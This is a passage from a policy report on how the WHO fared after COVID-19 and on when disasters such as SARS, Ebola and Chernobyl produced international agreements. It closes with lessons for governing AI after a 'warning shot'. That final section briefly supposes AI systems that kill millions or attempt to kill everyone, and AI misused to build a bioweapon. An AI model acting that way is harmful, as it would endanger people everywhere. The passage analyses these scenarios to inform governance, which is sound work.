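Even on these generous assumptions, the amounts in the last two rows replace only 28 percent of those in the first two. The $90 million is uncertain because eNCA gave it as a yearly figure, while Swissinfo described it as the boost for 2026 and 2027 together. The yearly figure fits the other numbers better. A first 20 percent rise would have taken annual dues from $490 million in 2019 to about $590 million, of which the United States owed about $130 million. Another 20 percent rise on the remaining $460 million would add about $92 million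 a year.

These figures also give a rough measure of how much more freedom the WHO has gained. Dues from everyone except the United States would now be about $550 million a year, 12 percent more than the WHO received from all its members in 2019, but inflation since then has more than offset the increase. Anderson reported that dues would cover 40 percent of the new base budget, but $550 million a year would cover about 26 percent, and even if the United States paid its share, the figure would be nearer a third. Any rise in the percentage is partly due to the smaller budget, and the WHO depends less on voluntary gifts than it did in 2019 mainly because it has lost so many of them.

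### Fewer staff

The WHO had 9,401 staff at the start of 2025. It expected to lose 2,371 of them by June 2026, according to Reuters' *WHO to lose a quarter of its workforce by mid-2026, document shows*. Fletcher (2025), in *WHO Cutting Up to 25% of Staff by June 2026*, broke this down into 1,282 abolished posts and 1,089 departures for reasons such as retirement and expired contracts. The Geneva headquarters was to lose 28 percent of its workforce and the African region 25 percent.

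The organization projected a headcount of about 7,360 after the cuts, its lowest since 2014. It had added more than 1,400 posts under Tedros, partly because of COVID-19, so the cuts reversed all of the growth of the pandemic years and some earlier growth. The loss of capacity is harder to measure because the WHO also employed the equivalent of more than 8,000 full-time consultants and other non-staff workers in 2024, and its report to members did not include the number who would remain. Some staff told Fletcher that managers had abolished regular jobs while leaving the non-staff workforce largely intact.

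The WHO was completing these cuts as the 2026 Ebola outbreak spread through eastern Congo. The emergency declaration came quickly, but containing an outbreak takes far more people.

### What China has paid

China seemed the obvious country to fill the funding gap, and at the Assembly in May 2025 Vice Premier Liu Guozhong promised $500 million over five years. China also became the largest payer of compulsory dues as the United States stopped paying. This had more effect on headlines than on funding, because China's dues rose under the same formula as everyone else's.

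China's pledge averages $100 million a year, about 15 percent of what the United States had been giving. It was unclear from the start how much of this was new money. Anderson could not establish whether the pledge included the increase in China's dues. He also mentioned a Chinese commitment of $50 million a year towards the 2026–2027 budget. The two figures would be consistent if China already owed about half of the pledged money, but China has not published a breakdown.

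There is also little sign that China has paid the $500 million it pledged. *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, reported that the WHO's list of pledges gave amounts for Switzerland, Sweden and Qatar but marked China's as "to be confirmed". China's mission in Geneva said only that the total covered dues and support for projects. After 17 months, no public record showed a specific payment. A Taiwanese outlet has reasons to be critical of Beijing, and China may have paid without a public record. But The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) also reported that China's voluntary donations had stayed low in 2025.

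This weakens Trump's claim that China controls the WHO, at least on money. It also weakens the hope that another great power will automatically take over when one leaves. China has been more willing to seek influence, and according to 林 it has put forward the public health official Song Li to succeed Tedros as Director-General.

### Where capacity grew instead

Governments did spend money on preparing for the next pandemic, and some gave new powers to institutions other than the WHO.

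In September 2021 the European Commission created the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA) to develop, buy and stockpile vaccines, medicines and equipment. It planned to spend €6 billion through HERA between 2022 and 2027, or about €1 billion a year for the European Union alone. That is roughly half of the WHO's new base budget each year for the whole world.

EU governments also accepted more supervision from each other than they would accept from the WHO. Under laws they adopted in late 2022, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control assesses every member state's preparedness plans every three years, and can recommend measures and send teams to outbreaks. The Commission can recognize a health emergency at the European level without waiting for Tedros. These powers are modest, because the centre's recommendations do not bind anyone. But its regular outside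 assessments resemble those that the expert committee on the IHR proposed for the whole world in 2021, which governments left out of the amended rules.

The African Union launched a disease agency, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), in 2017. In 2022 African leaders made it autonomous and gave its director-general the power to declare a continental emergency. He first used this power for mpox on 13 August 2024, one day before the WHO declared an international emergency over the same disease. The continental declaration does not bind states either, and mostly serves to attract attention and money.

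African governments had learned during the vaccine shortage that they could not count on the rest of the world to supply them. But much of the money for the new capacity still came from outside the continent. The largest early commitment was $1.3 billion from the Mastercard Foundation, a Canadian charity, for a vaccination programme it ran with Africa CDC from 2021.

In 2022 donors set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank to help poorer countries with laboratories, disease surveillance and health workers. It awarded about $885 million in its first two rounds of grants. It is the closest match to the financing facility that the Independent Panel wanted, but the panel had asked for $5 billion to $10 billion a year. The WHO advises the fund and leads its technical panel, while donors and recipient countries share control of the money. The United States was the largest early donor, so placing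 the fund at the World Bank did not remove the dependence on one country.

The United States replaced its WHO membership with direct deals. Rubio and Kennedy promised to work through "direct, bilateral, and results-driven partnerships", and AABB's *US Completes Withdrawal From WHO* (2026) reported that the government was moving its former WHO activities into such arrangements. In the first big agreement, with Kenya in December 2025, the United States offered up to $1.6 billion over five years and Kenya promised to raise its own health spending by $850 million.

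The American contribution for Kenya alone averages $320 million a year, nearly half of what the United States had been giving the WHO. But most of it continued earlier American aid for HIV and other diseases, so it was not simply money diverted from the WHO.

American officials also asked African governments to sign separate agreements on sharing samples. Drafts that became public in late 2025 required a country to hand over samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens within days, without a guaranteed share of any vaccine. Poor countries had refused those terms in the negotiations on the PABS annex, but refusing is much harder for a government whose HIV clinics the United States funds. A network of such deals would give the United States early access to new pathogens without joining the Pandemic Agreement, and other countries would gain less by withholding their own samples.

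The WHO did gain some new capacity. It opened a centre for pandemic intelligence in 2021, and in October 2026 it set the centre a goal of detecting new threats within 24 hours, as allAfrica reported. The centre analyses information but cannot make governments provide it.

### Whether the new bodies weaken the WHO

These bodies could be taking money and tasks from the WHO, or doing work that it was never able to do.

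The dates support the second view for most of these bodies. Governments created HERA, strengthened Africa CDC and set up the Pandemic Fund in 2021 and 2022, when the WHO's income was high and its members had just agreed to raise their dues. The bodies also did different work from the WHO, which has never kept large stockpiles of vaccines for rich countries or financed laboratories on the scale of a development bank. The Independent Panel had advised the WHO to stay mostly out of buying supplies. The EU can supervise its members more closely than the WHO can because they already share courts, a budget and a parliament. If nobody would otherwise have checked these countries' preparedness, the EU's checks took nothing from the WHO.

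Having more than one institution also provides some safety. A regional body can raise the alarm first if a Director-General hesitates, as Tedros did in January 2020, and a region with its own stockpile is less exposed if a large donor leaves.

The other view is more persuasive about the future than about the past. A government with its own stockpile and disease agency gains less from a strong WHO, so it has less reason to pay for one or obey it. Rich regions will find it easiest to build such agencies, which could leave the WHO serving mainly countries that cannot afford to pay for it. The new bodies also seek money from the same health and finance ministries as the WHO, while aid is falling. When the Assembly agreed in May 2026 to review the whole system, members mentioned growing regional capacity but also complained that the growing number of health organizations had led to "power imbalances,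 fragmentation and duplication", according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*.

The American agreements are the one clear case of replacement. Trump's order told officials to find others to do the WHO's work, and American funding for the WHO stopped at the same time. It is doubtful that the new arrangements will work as well, particularly for outbreaks. A bilateral deal with Kenya gives the United States information about Kenya, but the next new virus may appear in a country that has no deal, such as China. Despite its weaknesses in January 2020, the WHO had the right to ask such countries for information.

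The two views lead to a similar result for the WHO's share of the work. Governments built a good deal of new capacity in response to the pandemic, but they put most of it where they had more control: in their own region, in a fund with donors on its board, or in an agreement between two governments. Supporters of the prediction could fairly count the EU's new powers as centralization too, since 27 states handed tasks to a common body. This suggests that a crisis can centralize authority where states already trust each other enough to share a budget, but the pandemic moved little authority to the WHO.

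The review that the Assembly ordered could still change this. The WHO is hosting it, and Tedros must present options at the May 2027 meeting, where governments also hope to adopt the annex and the United States is due to lose its vote.

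## Comparison with SARS, Ebola and Chernobyl

The size of a disaster isn't the only thing that decides what happens to the central body. COVID-19 killed millions of people and left the WHO with a second level of alarm, hardly any new power and a smaller budget. SARS, a related disease, killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003, and WHO members then let the Director-General declare an international emergency even if the country where it began objects. The Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 led to two treaties within five months.

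### SARS and the 2005 regulations

SARS appeared in southern China in November 2002. The Chinese government tried to suppress the news, but people spread it by text message, email and the internet. According to *SARS, Governance and the Globalization of Disease* (Fidler, 2004), the government then admitted there was an outbreak but kept trying to hide its size until mid-April 2003.

China broke no international rule by doing this. The IHR then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and the WHO could publish information about an outbreak only if the government concerned approved. *SARS* (Fidler, 2004), a shorter paper by the same legal scholar, notes that China had no duty to report its cases and no express duty to cooperate with the WHO.

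The WHO's Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, called SARS a worldwide health threat in March 2003. In April the WHO advised travellers to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and the Chinese province of Guangdong, and within weeks it had extended the advice to ten areas, including some in Canada and Taiwan. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen (2014) found in *WHO decides on the exception?* that the WHO's members had never given it a mandate to issue travel warnings. The WHO also publicly criticized China for withholding information, although it had traditionally avoided criticizing its members.

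The warnings were not binding, but Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal (2022) note that they still affected the political and economic interests of the places concerned. The governments on the list protested while working to meet the WHO's criteria for removal. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, quotes a Washington Post article that compared the WHO to the unelected leader of a crowded lifeboat, which "gave orders that no one wanted to be the first to disobey".

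By early July 2003 health workers had broken the last known chains of SARS infection by isolating patients and tracing and quarantining their contacts. The WHO deserved some of the credit, because it had alerted hospitals and coordinated the research. But the SARS virus was easier to stop than the one that causes COVID-19. People with SARS mostly became infectious after they fell ill, so isolating the sick worked well, whereas people with COVID-19 often infect others before they have symptoms. Even if the WHO had acted as boldly in 2020, it probably would not have contained the outbreak.

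The revision of the IHR had begun in 1995, eight years before SARS. The WHO's staff wanted the rules to cover every dangerous outbreak instead of a short list of diseases. They also wanted to use information from sources other than governments, which they had already started doing unofficially by following outbreak reports on the internet. The talks made little progress because nobody could say in advance which unknown diseases would count as emergencies, or what the WHO might recommend in response.

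SARS ended the stalemate. The World Health Assembly approved the WHO's actions in May 2003, during the outbreak, and adopted the new regulations two years later. The regulations gave the Director-General the final decision on whether an emergency exists and let the WHO act on unofficial reports. According to Think Global Health's *World Health Organization and Pandemic Politics*, the WHO's leadership during SARS made this change possible. The ideas predated SARS, but without the outbreak governments might have argued about them for many more years. This is the best evidence in global health for the prediction that crises strengthen central bodies.

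The new rules also restrained the WHO in some ways. The Director-General now has to consult the affected government and a committee of experts, whereas in 2003 the WHO issued travel warnings without involving the governments concerned. Some scholars consider this a significant check. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen think it is very weak, because the Director-General can overrule the committee. But Tedros waited for his divided committee in January 2020. The WHO had more legal authority in 2020 than in 2003 but was much gentler with China, so the Director-General's willingness to confront a government may matter as much as the written powers.

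### When emergency powers last

Christian Kreuder-Sonnen, a political scientist, has developed a theory of such episodes, which he calls "authority leaps". In these, an international organization suddenly and openly goes beyond its normal powers and says that an emergency makes this necessary. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, for example, the UN Security Council ordered every state to adopt laws against the financing of terrorism. Most states had not joined the existing treaty on the subject, and the Council had never before made general laws for the whole world. Other scholars had mostly studied how international organizations expand slowly, through small steps that governments hardly notice.

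An organization often keeps such powers after the emergency. In Kreuder-Sonnen's account, it can usually take them only if the most powerful states support or at least tolerate the move, and those states can later block attempts to reverse it. Voting rules that require large majorities also protect the new arrangement. In the SARS case, precedent mattered most, because the WHO could point to an outbreak it had helped to stop. The burden had also fallen mainly on China and Canada, while other powerful states were protected. *China vs the WHO* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) adds that the WHO never openly argued that health security should take priority over sovereignty, but acted as if it did, and that the results strengthened its position in the later debate.

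Governments sometimes cut emergency powers back instead. Kreuder-Sonnen argues in *International Organizations' Emergency Powers* (E-International Relations) that the outcome depends on which side persuades others about whether the measures were proportionate. Those who want to keep the powers are more likely to prevail if the threat still looks serious and the measures seem to have worked, and their opponents if the measures violated widely accepted rights. The Security Council kept its new power to legislate but had to add protections for people it put on terrorism blacklists, after European judges and human rights groups objected that these people had no way to appeal.

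The WHO faced a backlash of this kind after the swine flu pandemic. In April 2009 Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared the first emergency under the new regulations, on the advice of a committee whose members the WHO kept secret. In May the WHO quietly removed references to severe illness and death from the description of a pandemic on its website, and in June it declared a pandemic. According to Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, 22 European governments had signed vaccine contracts that depended on such a declaration, and the WHO's decision activated eleven of them. The disease proved fairly mild, and governments had large stocks of vaccine they did not need.

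When the WHO published the names of the committee's members in 2010, critics found that many of them had close ties to drug companies that had profited. A review found no direct evidence that the industry had influenced the WHO's decisions, but criticized the WHO's secrecy and its handling of conflicts of interest. The Director-General kept the power to declare emergencies, but had to expect much closer scrutiny when using it.

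This theory helps to explain why COVID-19 produced modest results. The WHO made no comparable leap in early 2020, so its supporters later had no successful new practice to write into law, and governments had to negotiate any new power from the beginning.

The theory is less useful for predicting the next case, because it is much harder to judge before an emergency than after it whether people will see a measure as necessary and effective. Kreuder-Sonnen also says it remains an open question when organizations take such powers, since in many crises they do not.

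### Ebola and the WHO's emergencies programme

The WHO learned of an Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned in June that the epidemic was out of control, but Margaret Chan, the WHO's director-general, did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. More than 11,000 people died in total, almost all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. The WHO had reason to fear declaring an emergency too early, because it had been criticised for overreacting to swine flu in 2009. It had also cut its emergency staff, and the three governments worried about their economies.

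Kreuder-Sonnen and Hanrieder (2014), in *The WHO's new emergency powers*, noted that the Ebola emergency declaration was only the third under the 2005 International Health Regulations. In September 2014 the United Nations set up a separate mission to coordinate the response. Governments centralized some of the work, but in a temporary body outside the WHO.

Several reviews followed. The WHO itself commissioned one, led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain. Her panel concluded in 2015 that the organization had neither the capacity nor the culture to run a full emergency response. Its proposals included a contingency fund, a stronger emergency operation, an intermediate alert level and a 5 percent rise in compulsory dues.

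Member states accepted the reforms that required the least of them. In 2015 they agreed to a contingency fund with a target of $100 million, so that the WHO could send people and supplies before donors responded to an appeal. A review of the swine flu response had proposed a fund of the same size in 2011, but governments had not set it up. The new fund relied on voluntary contributions and stayed well below its target in its first years. In 2016 the Assembly approved the WHO Health Emergencies Programme, which put emergency staff at headquarters and in the regions under one budget and one chain of command. Governments raised their dues by 3 percent but did not change the system for declaring international health emergencies.

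These reforms made a practical difference. Michael Ryan was running the emergencies programme when COVID-19 appeared, and without it the WHO would have had fewer people to send. But the reforms gave the WHO no new legal power. Debre and Dijkstra (2021), in *COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations*, describe both SARS and Ebola as cases in which shortcomings led to more authority for the WHO. For Ebola, this is true only if "authority" includes staff, money and tasks.

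### Chernobyl and the two nuclear conventions

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not tell other countries about the accident until workers at the Forsmark plant in Sweden detected unusual radiation on 28 April and Sweden asked for an explanation. Fallout reached Scandinavia and Germany. The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people that year and later resettled another 210,000. No treaty had obliged the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours about such an accident.

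The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body for nuclear energy, quickly brought governments together. It was a useful forum because the Soviet Union was already a member and both sides in the Cold War respected its experts. By early 1985 it had also published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents and on mutual help, which negotiators could build on. Governments adopted two conventions on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

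The notification convention requires a state to warn, directly or through the IAEA, countries that an accident may affect, and to give details such as the time, place and likely cause. It applies when a release of radiation could matter for safety in another country. States can choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons.

Under the assistance convention, a government can ask other countries or the IAEA for help after an accident. The countries it asks must quickly decide whether they can help, but they may refuse. The government receiving help normally keeps overall control of that help within its own territory.

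Neither convention let the IAEA inspect a reactor's safety, order a country to close one or punish a government that failed to report an accident. The agency mostly passed on warnings and requests. Its safety standards remained voluntary, and the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety relied on governments to review each other's reports.

The response to Chernobyl was therefore fast but did little to centralize authority. It created clear duties and gave the IAEA a few new tasks, but almost no power over states. The Independent Panel was hoping for much more than this when it compared COVID-19 to Chernobyl. The 2024 amendments to the IHR, which added a new alarm and modest duties, arguably did as much for the WHO as the two conventions had done for the IAEA, but they came more than four years after the outbreak.

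### Five conditions for an agreement

People who hope that an AI warning shot, meaning an event that makes a larger future danger plain, would lead to international agreements have compared past disasters to see when this happened. One such comparison arrived at five conditions:

- A trusted international institution with the right expertise already exists.
- The cause of the disaster is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
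- Political conditions favour cooperation, and important states see it as being in their interest.
- Workable solutions are ready before the crisis.

The table gives a judgement on each condition for four crises.

| Condition | SARS | Ebola, 2014 | Chernobyl | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Yes: the WHO | Yes: the WHO | Yes: the IAEA | Yes: the WHO |
| Clear cause | Yes: a new virus and obvious concealment | Yes: a known virus | Yes: one reactor | Partly: a known virus of disputed origin |
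| Cross-border harm | Yes: cases in about 30 countries and territories | Partly: nearly all deaths in three countries | Yes: fallout across Europe | Yes: worldwide |
| Political alignment | Yes: China had little support and soon cooperated | Partly: agreement on aid but not on new powers | Yes: Soviet leaders accepted new duties | No: disputes between the US and China, and between rich and poor states |
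| Ready solutions | Yes: a draft revision of the IHR | Partly: a fund, but no agreed plan for reforming the WHO | Yes: the IAEA's guidelines | Partly: many reports, but no accepted plan for sharing vaccines |

If each "yes" counts as one point and each "partly" as half a point, SARS and Chernobyl each score 5, Ebola 3.5 and COVID-19 3. The scores fit the history fairly well, since SARS and Chernobyl soon led to binding rules. The row on solutions is the most informative, because governments acted quickly on ideas that experts had already worked out but slowly on vaccine-sharing, whose basic design they were still arguing about during the crisis.

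This fit is only weak evidence. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and four cases cover at most four of them. The disasters were also chosen because they were famous, rather than by taking every serious crisis from some period. All four had an existing institution, so the comparison cannot show whether having one helps. It seems very plausible that the Chernobyl conventions would have taken much longer without the IAEA, but that conclusion comes from knowing how the talks went, not from this comparison.

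Knowing the result can also easily change how one scores the conditions. In May 1986 a careful observer might have answered "no" on political alignment, because the accident involved a secretive superpower during the Cold War. Soviet leaders' willingness to sign is part of the evidence for alignment, so using alignment to explain why they signed is close to circular. In early 2020 an observer might have pointed to the shared danger of COVID-19 and answered "yes".

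The conditions are also meant to explain agreements, which are different from transfers of power. COVID-19 led to a treaty text and amended regulations, so it is a partial success if judged by agreements. It does much worse if judged by whether the WHO ended up with more authority, money and members.

Two other nuclear accidents provide a little more evidence that cross-border harm is important. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 caused almost no harm abroad, and governments responded with domestic reforms and voluntary cooperation. The Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011 had the same official severity rating as Chernobyl, but its worst effects were in Japan, and it produced only a non-binding action plan at the IAEA. The limited response to Fukushima may also have been due to earlier agreements. By 2011 states already had duties to warn each other and procedures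 for requesting help, and the remaining proposals, such as compulsory safety upgrades for old reactors, would have been more burdensome.

### Other explanations

*The size of the harm.* COVID-19 was the deadliest of these four crises, with nearly 4,000 times as many confirmed deaths as SARS by April 2021, but SARS led to the more important new power for the WHO. A very large disaster may even make cooperation harder, because every government needs the same scarce supplies. But the Second World War was worse still and led to new institutions, so greater harm probably does not consistently strengthen or weaken international bodies. Fear of what could have happened may also matter more than the final death toll. When governments were deciding how to respond to SARS, it looked capable of becoming a much larger disaster.

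What states have to give up explains more of the differences. The Chernobyl conventions required a government to warn its neighbours about an accident. The 2005 regulations took away governments' control over official outbreak news, but the internet had already made such news hard to suppress. After Ebola, governments had to provide a small amount of money. The PABS annex would require commitments on vaccines and genetic data that may be worth billions of dollars in a pandemic.

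Comparing the COVID-19 reforms with each other also supports this explanation. Governments agreed in 2024 on a new alert level and national coordinating offices, but were still arguing in late 2026 about sharing pathogens and vaccines. This comparison is fairer than one between SARS and COVID-19 because most of the same governments took part in both negotiations during the same period. The burden on governments does not explain everything, however, since the United States rejected even the mild amendments to the IHR.

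The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals in 1986, and both accepted the nuclear conventions within months. So rivalry does not prevent agreement when both sides share a narrow goal. Reactor accidents threatened both superpowers and their allies, and better warnings gave neither side a military advantage.

Debre and Dijkstra examined rivalry across a larger group. They searched the websites of 75 international organizations for new activities between March and June 2020, and rated each response from zero to five. They counted 22 organizations that did little or nothing about COVID-19, 35 that mainly used their existing tools, and 18 that took on new tasks or created new tools. Having both the United States and China as members made no statistically significant difference. Organizations with more staff and those with broad mandates were more likely to expand.

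This is some evidence that rivalry does not stop an organization's staff from acting in an emergency. But joint membership is a crude measure of rivalry, as Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge, and four months is too short to tell whether a change will last. They counted the WHO as having expanded because it had begun to help manage the world's supply of medical goods, but during the same four months the United States announced that it was leaving the organization. Rivalry may do more damage later, when governments have to approve money and new laws.

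Members may be more willing to strengthen an international body after a crisis if it seems to have succeeded. They let the WHO keep the powers it had used against SARS and demanded more restraint after swine flu, which fits this explanation well. Ebola complicates it, because members gave the WHO more staff and money after a widely recognized failure. They seem to have concluded that it had lacked the capacity to act. An organization can therefore gain resources by failing if its members think it tried to do the right thing with too little, but it is less likely to gain power over them. After COVID-19, governments could not agree on whether the WHO had been too weak or had used its authority badly, and the dispute over the virus's origin prolonged that disagreement.

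The demands that reforms placed on governments and the reputation of the central body together explain these cases better than the number of deaths does. After SARS, governments were considering a change that required fairly little of them and that the WHO had already tried with apparent success. After COVID-19, the changes that required little of governments added little, the valuable ones required a lot, and the WHO had no comparable success to point to.

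### Evidence from larger samples

*Economic Crises and the Survival of International Organizations* found that economic crises tend to make organizations last longer. The study covers 448 organizations between 1970 and 2014, 73 of which died. It counts currency, banking and debt crises among each organization's members and controls for other factors, such as the number of members. An organization whose members had no such crises had about an 86 percent chance of surviving for 60 years, compared with 97 percent for one whose members had six or seven crises a year.

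For organizations with an economic mandate, the estimated chance of survival rose even more, from 70 to 97 percent. The study found no clear effect for those with narrow social, technical or security mandates. This suggests that states value an organization more after a crisis if it can help with that kind of crisis. But survival is a low standard, because nobody seriously expected COVID-19 to end the WHO, and an organization can survive for decades with little money or influence.

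Heerma van Voss and Lenz, in *Good Crises Wasted?*, studied money and staff, which are closer to what centralization means. They followed three global organizations for health, finance and nuclear safety from their founding after the Second World War until 2020. After a crisis in an organization's own field, its core budget and staff grew more slowly. The effect was largest after three to five years, when annual budget growth was one to two percentage points lower. As an illustration, a budget growing by 3 percent a year is about 16 percent larger after five years, compared with 5 percent larger at 1 percent growth.

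Heerma van Voss and Lenz also examined rich countries' contributions to the WHO between 1990 and 2020. Countries that suffered severe epidemics gave much more in voluntary, earmarked money at first, but the increase faded after about two years. They think that governments want solutions after a crisis but resist giving international organizations money to spend freely.

With only three organizations in the sample, one unusual history could change the average a lot. The data also end too early to include the aftermath of COVID-19. The WHO's finances since then only partly fit the pattern. Voluntary contributions jumped in 2020, and the budget shrank after the United States left. But members also agreed to raise compulsory dues, which governments usually become less willing to pay after a crisis.

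## What the pandemic implies for an AI catastrophe

AI has no equivalent of the WHO, so nobody can compare such a body's powers and budget before and after an AI disaster. People who expect a disaster to change how the world governs AI may mean that governments will tighten control at home, for example by licensing AI companies or ordering them to switch off a model. Or they may mean that governments will make agreements with each other, such as one to report accidents, or that they will give lasting powers, money and tasks to one international body.

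The pandemic supports some of these predictions much more than others. Governments closed borders and businesses within weeks, but took more than four years to agree on new international rules, most of them mild. The WHO gained hardly any power and lost its largest funder. Much of the disagreement about what COVID-19 implies for AI comes from people having different predictions in mind.

### Whether warning shots would change much

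The best-known pessimistic argument is about limits on dangerous research and hardly mentions international bodies. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, made it in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). He recalled that in early 2021 he had told people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, to do all they could to make governments act sensibly on biological risks. He saw this as a practice run for AI.

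His test was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more contagious or more deadly to study it. Soares thought governments should have found it easy to ban. They often fund the research themselves, few researchers want to do it, and he thought it had little value. Dealing with AI is harder because AI companies have enormous sums at stake and the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. If governments would not ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic that had killed tens of millions of people, he saw little reason to expect them to succeed with AI.

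Soares repeated the argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By August 2025 the US government seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research, but countries were barely coordinating, and the subject had become more political. They also thought that people might draw the wrong lesson from a warning disaster. An AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt and fail, so the disaster would have to come from a weaker system. If a terrorist used such a system to make a biological weapon, AI companies might reply that they needed to build a better defensive AI as fast as possible.

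Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied to Soares that COVID-19 is only one example, and that governments can do one thing well while failing at something easier. On this view there is still perhaps a 10 percent chance that they would act sensibly on advanced AI. A commenter called Mau said governments had done fairly well at slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, a task he considered harder because many more states would want a bomb than would want to make viruses more dangerous.

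Others doubted that the nuclear case was a good guide to AI. The commenter LawrenceC pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and could pressure their allies. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to keep, whereas AI makes money. Kaj Sotala remembered the researcher Anders Sandberg concluding that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them.

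A commenter called Vaniver later argued that failing at something that looks easy must still be evidence about harder things. Mau agreed, but thought the evidence was much too weak to show that policy probably could not deliver what was needed. Mau seems right, since governments have too varied a record for one failure to show that.

The ban on gain-of-function research is also an awkward test, because nobody has established that a laboratory caused the pandemic. Fabian Schimpf noted that most governments believed the virus had come from animals, so they would not have taken the pandemic as a warning about laboratories. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, answered that governments had also neglected vaccine technology, which would help against a virus from either source. The US Congress did drop most of a proposed $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, which partly supports his point. But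 the European Union created a new agency to develop and buy vaccines, and the Pandemic Agreement includes a duty to plan for laboratory safety. Soares's complaint that he and his allies had achieved "approximately nothing" was fair about virus research in 2022, but it would be too strong as a description of all pandemic policy since then.

Several safety researchers had never placed their hopes in governments. Evan Hubinger expected a warning shot mainly to influence AI companies that already worried about the risk, and Rohin Shah thought it would lead to more technical research and make companies readier to adopt its results. Two people gave rough probabilities:

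- Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot at less than 10 percent. If one came, he saw an 80 percent chance that far more resources would go into safety, and then a 70 percent chance that this would be enough. Together these give less than 6 percent.
- Eli Lifland put the chance of at least one warning shot at 75 percent. He gave 50 percent to safety advocates having a good plan ready, 35 percent to their having the influence to carry it out, and 5 percent to the plan making the difference between catastrophe and a good future. The result is about 0.7 percent.

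They disagreed most about whether a warning shot would happen, partly because Lifland counted any event that frightened people about AI, even one unlike the dangers that worried him most. Both estimates were quick guesses. Neither estimate depends on a central body, nor does Mau's most practical suggestion. Only a few countries make the advanced chips that AI needs, so for some years their governments could shape what everyone else does with AI.

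### Lessons for gradual AI progress

In the first months of the pandemic in 2020, some AI safety researchers compared it with a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the world over years instead of days. Slow progress seems safer because it would give people time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that there was a problem. Governments had equivalent opportunities with COVID-19, and most made little use of them.

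The lessons of SARS did not fit a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month's warning from China, but most still failed to stock up on protective equipment or prepare enough tests. As late as March 2020, many people were comparing the disease to flu, and those who wanted early action seemed to be panicking. The same could happen with AI, because someone with a harmless robot at home may find it hard to believe that a much more capable system is dangerous.

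The main objection is that a pandemic moves much faster than AI would in a slow takeoff. Many governments took about two months to act in early 2020. An outbreak that doubles every four days grows about 30,000-fold in that time. If, for illustration, the danger from AI doubled every six months, a two-month delay would increase it by only about a quarter.

This is a good defence of emergency measures, but not of treaties and regulations. The amended IHR took effect more than five years after the first reports from Wuhan. At the same hypothetical rate, the danger from AI would have doubled at least ten times in that period, at least a thousandfold increase. So a slow takeoff might give national officials enough time but still be far too fast for international law.

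Another objection is that the aim with AI is to prevent dangerous systems from ever being deployed, and that weaker systems may fail for the same underlying reasons as stronger ones. Lessons from early failures would then carry over better than the lessons of SARS did. But many of the mistakes of 2020 concerned things that were already well understood. For example, American regulators initially slowed the expansion of testing, although experts knew that tests were essential. Governments did react faster to the Omicron variant in late 2021 than to the original virus, which suggests that they learn best when a new danger closely resembles the last one.

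*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, an online post from later in the pandemic, predicts a middling response to AI, with partial fixes, a lot of misinformation and no ban. It also predicts that people would have to live with advanced AI even after it had killed millions, as they did with COVID-19, which soon became impossible to eradicate. A reader objected that a middling response to AI might not be enough to survive. This is the most important difference from COVID-19, where a mediocre response led to many deaths but left every government standing and able to try again.

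### The Chatham House argument

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, they think binding coordination on AI may become possible only after a crisis. The United States and China each want an advantage over the other, and governments lack the expertise and money to supervise the companies. The EU set aside €1 billion to enforce its AI law, while the largest cloud companies were expected to invest $527 billion in 2026. A crisis could break this deadlock because it forces quick decisions and makes it harder for opponents to block change.

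They do not wish for a crisis, and they accept that some crises lead nowhere. In their account, four factors decide whether one produces lasting rules:

- *Framing.* People must see the event as a shared international danger, and not as an isolated failure.
- *Legitimate authority.* Some official or expert body must be able to decide quickly, and others must accept its right to do so.
- *Existing pathways.* Governments need laws, forums or emergency procedures that they can use at once, because crises speed up such mechanisms but rarely create them.
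- *Aligned incentives.* Enough important governments and companies must keep wanting the reform after the emergency has passed.

Wilkinson and colleagues' best example is the financial crisis of 2007–08, which began in the American mortgage market and wiped out more than $2 trillion in assets worldwide. Central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers to rescue banks. The G20 group of large economies became the main forum for economic cooperation, and its members turned the existing Financial Stability Forum into a stronger Financial Stability Board. Regulators also agreed on Basel III, a set of rules on how much capital banks must hold. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this response to harm that hit all the major economies at once, a cause that experts understood, institutions that already existed, and authority held by a small number of decision-makers.

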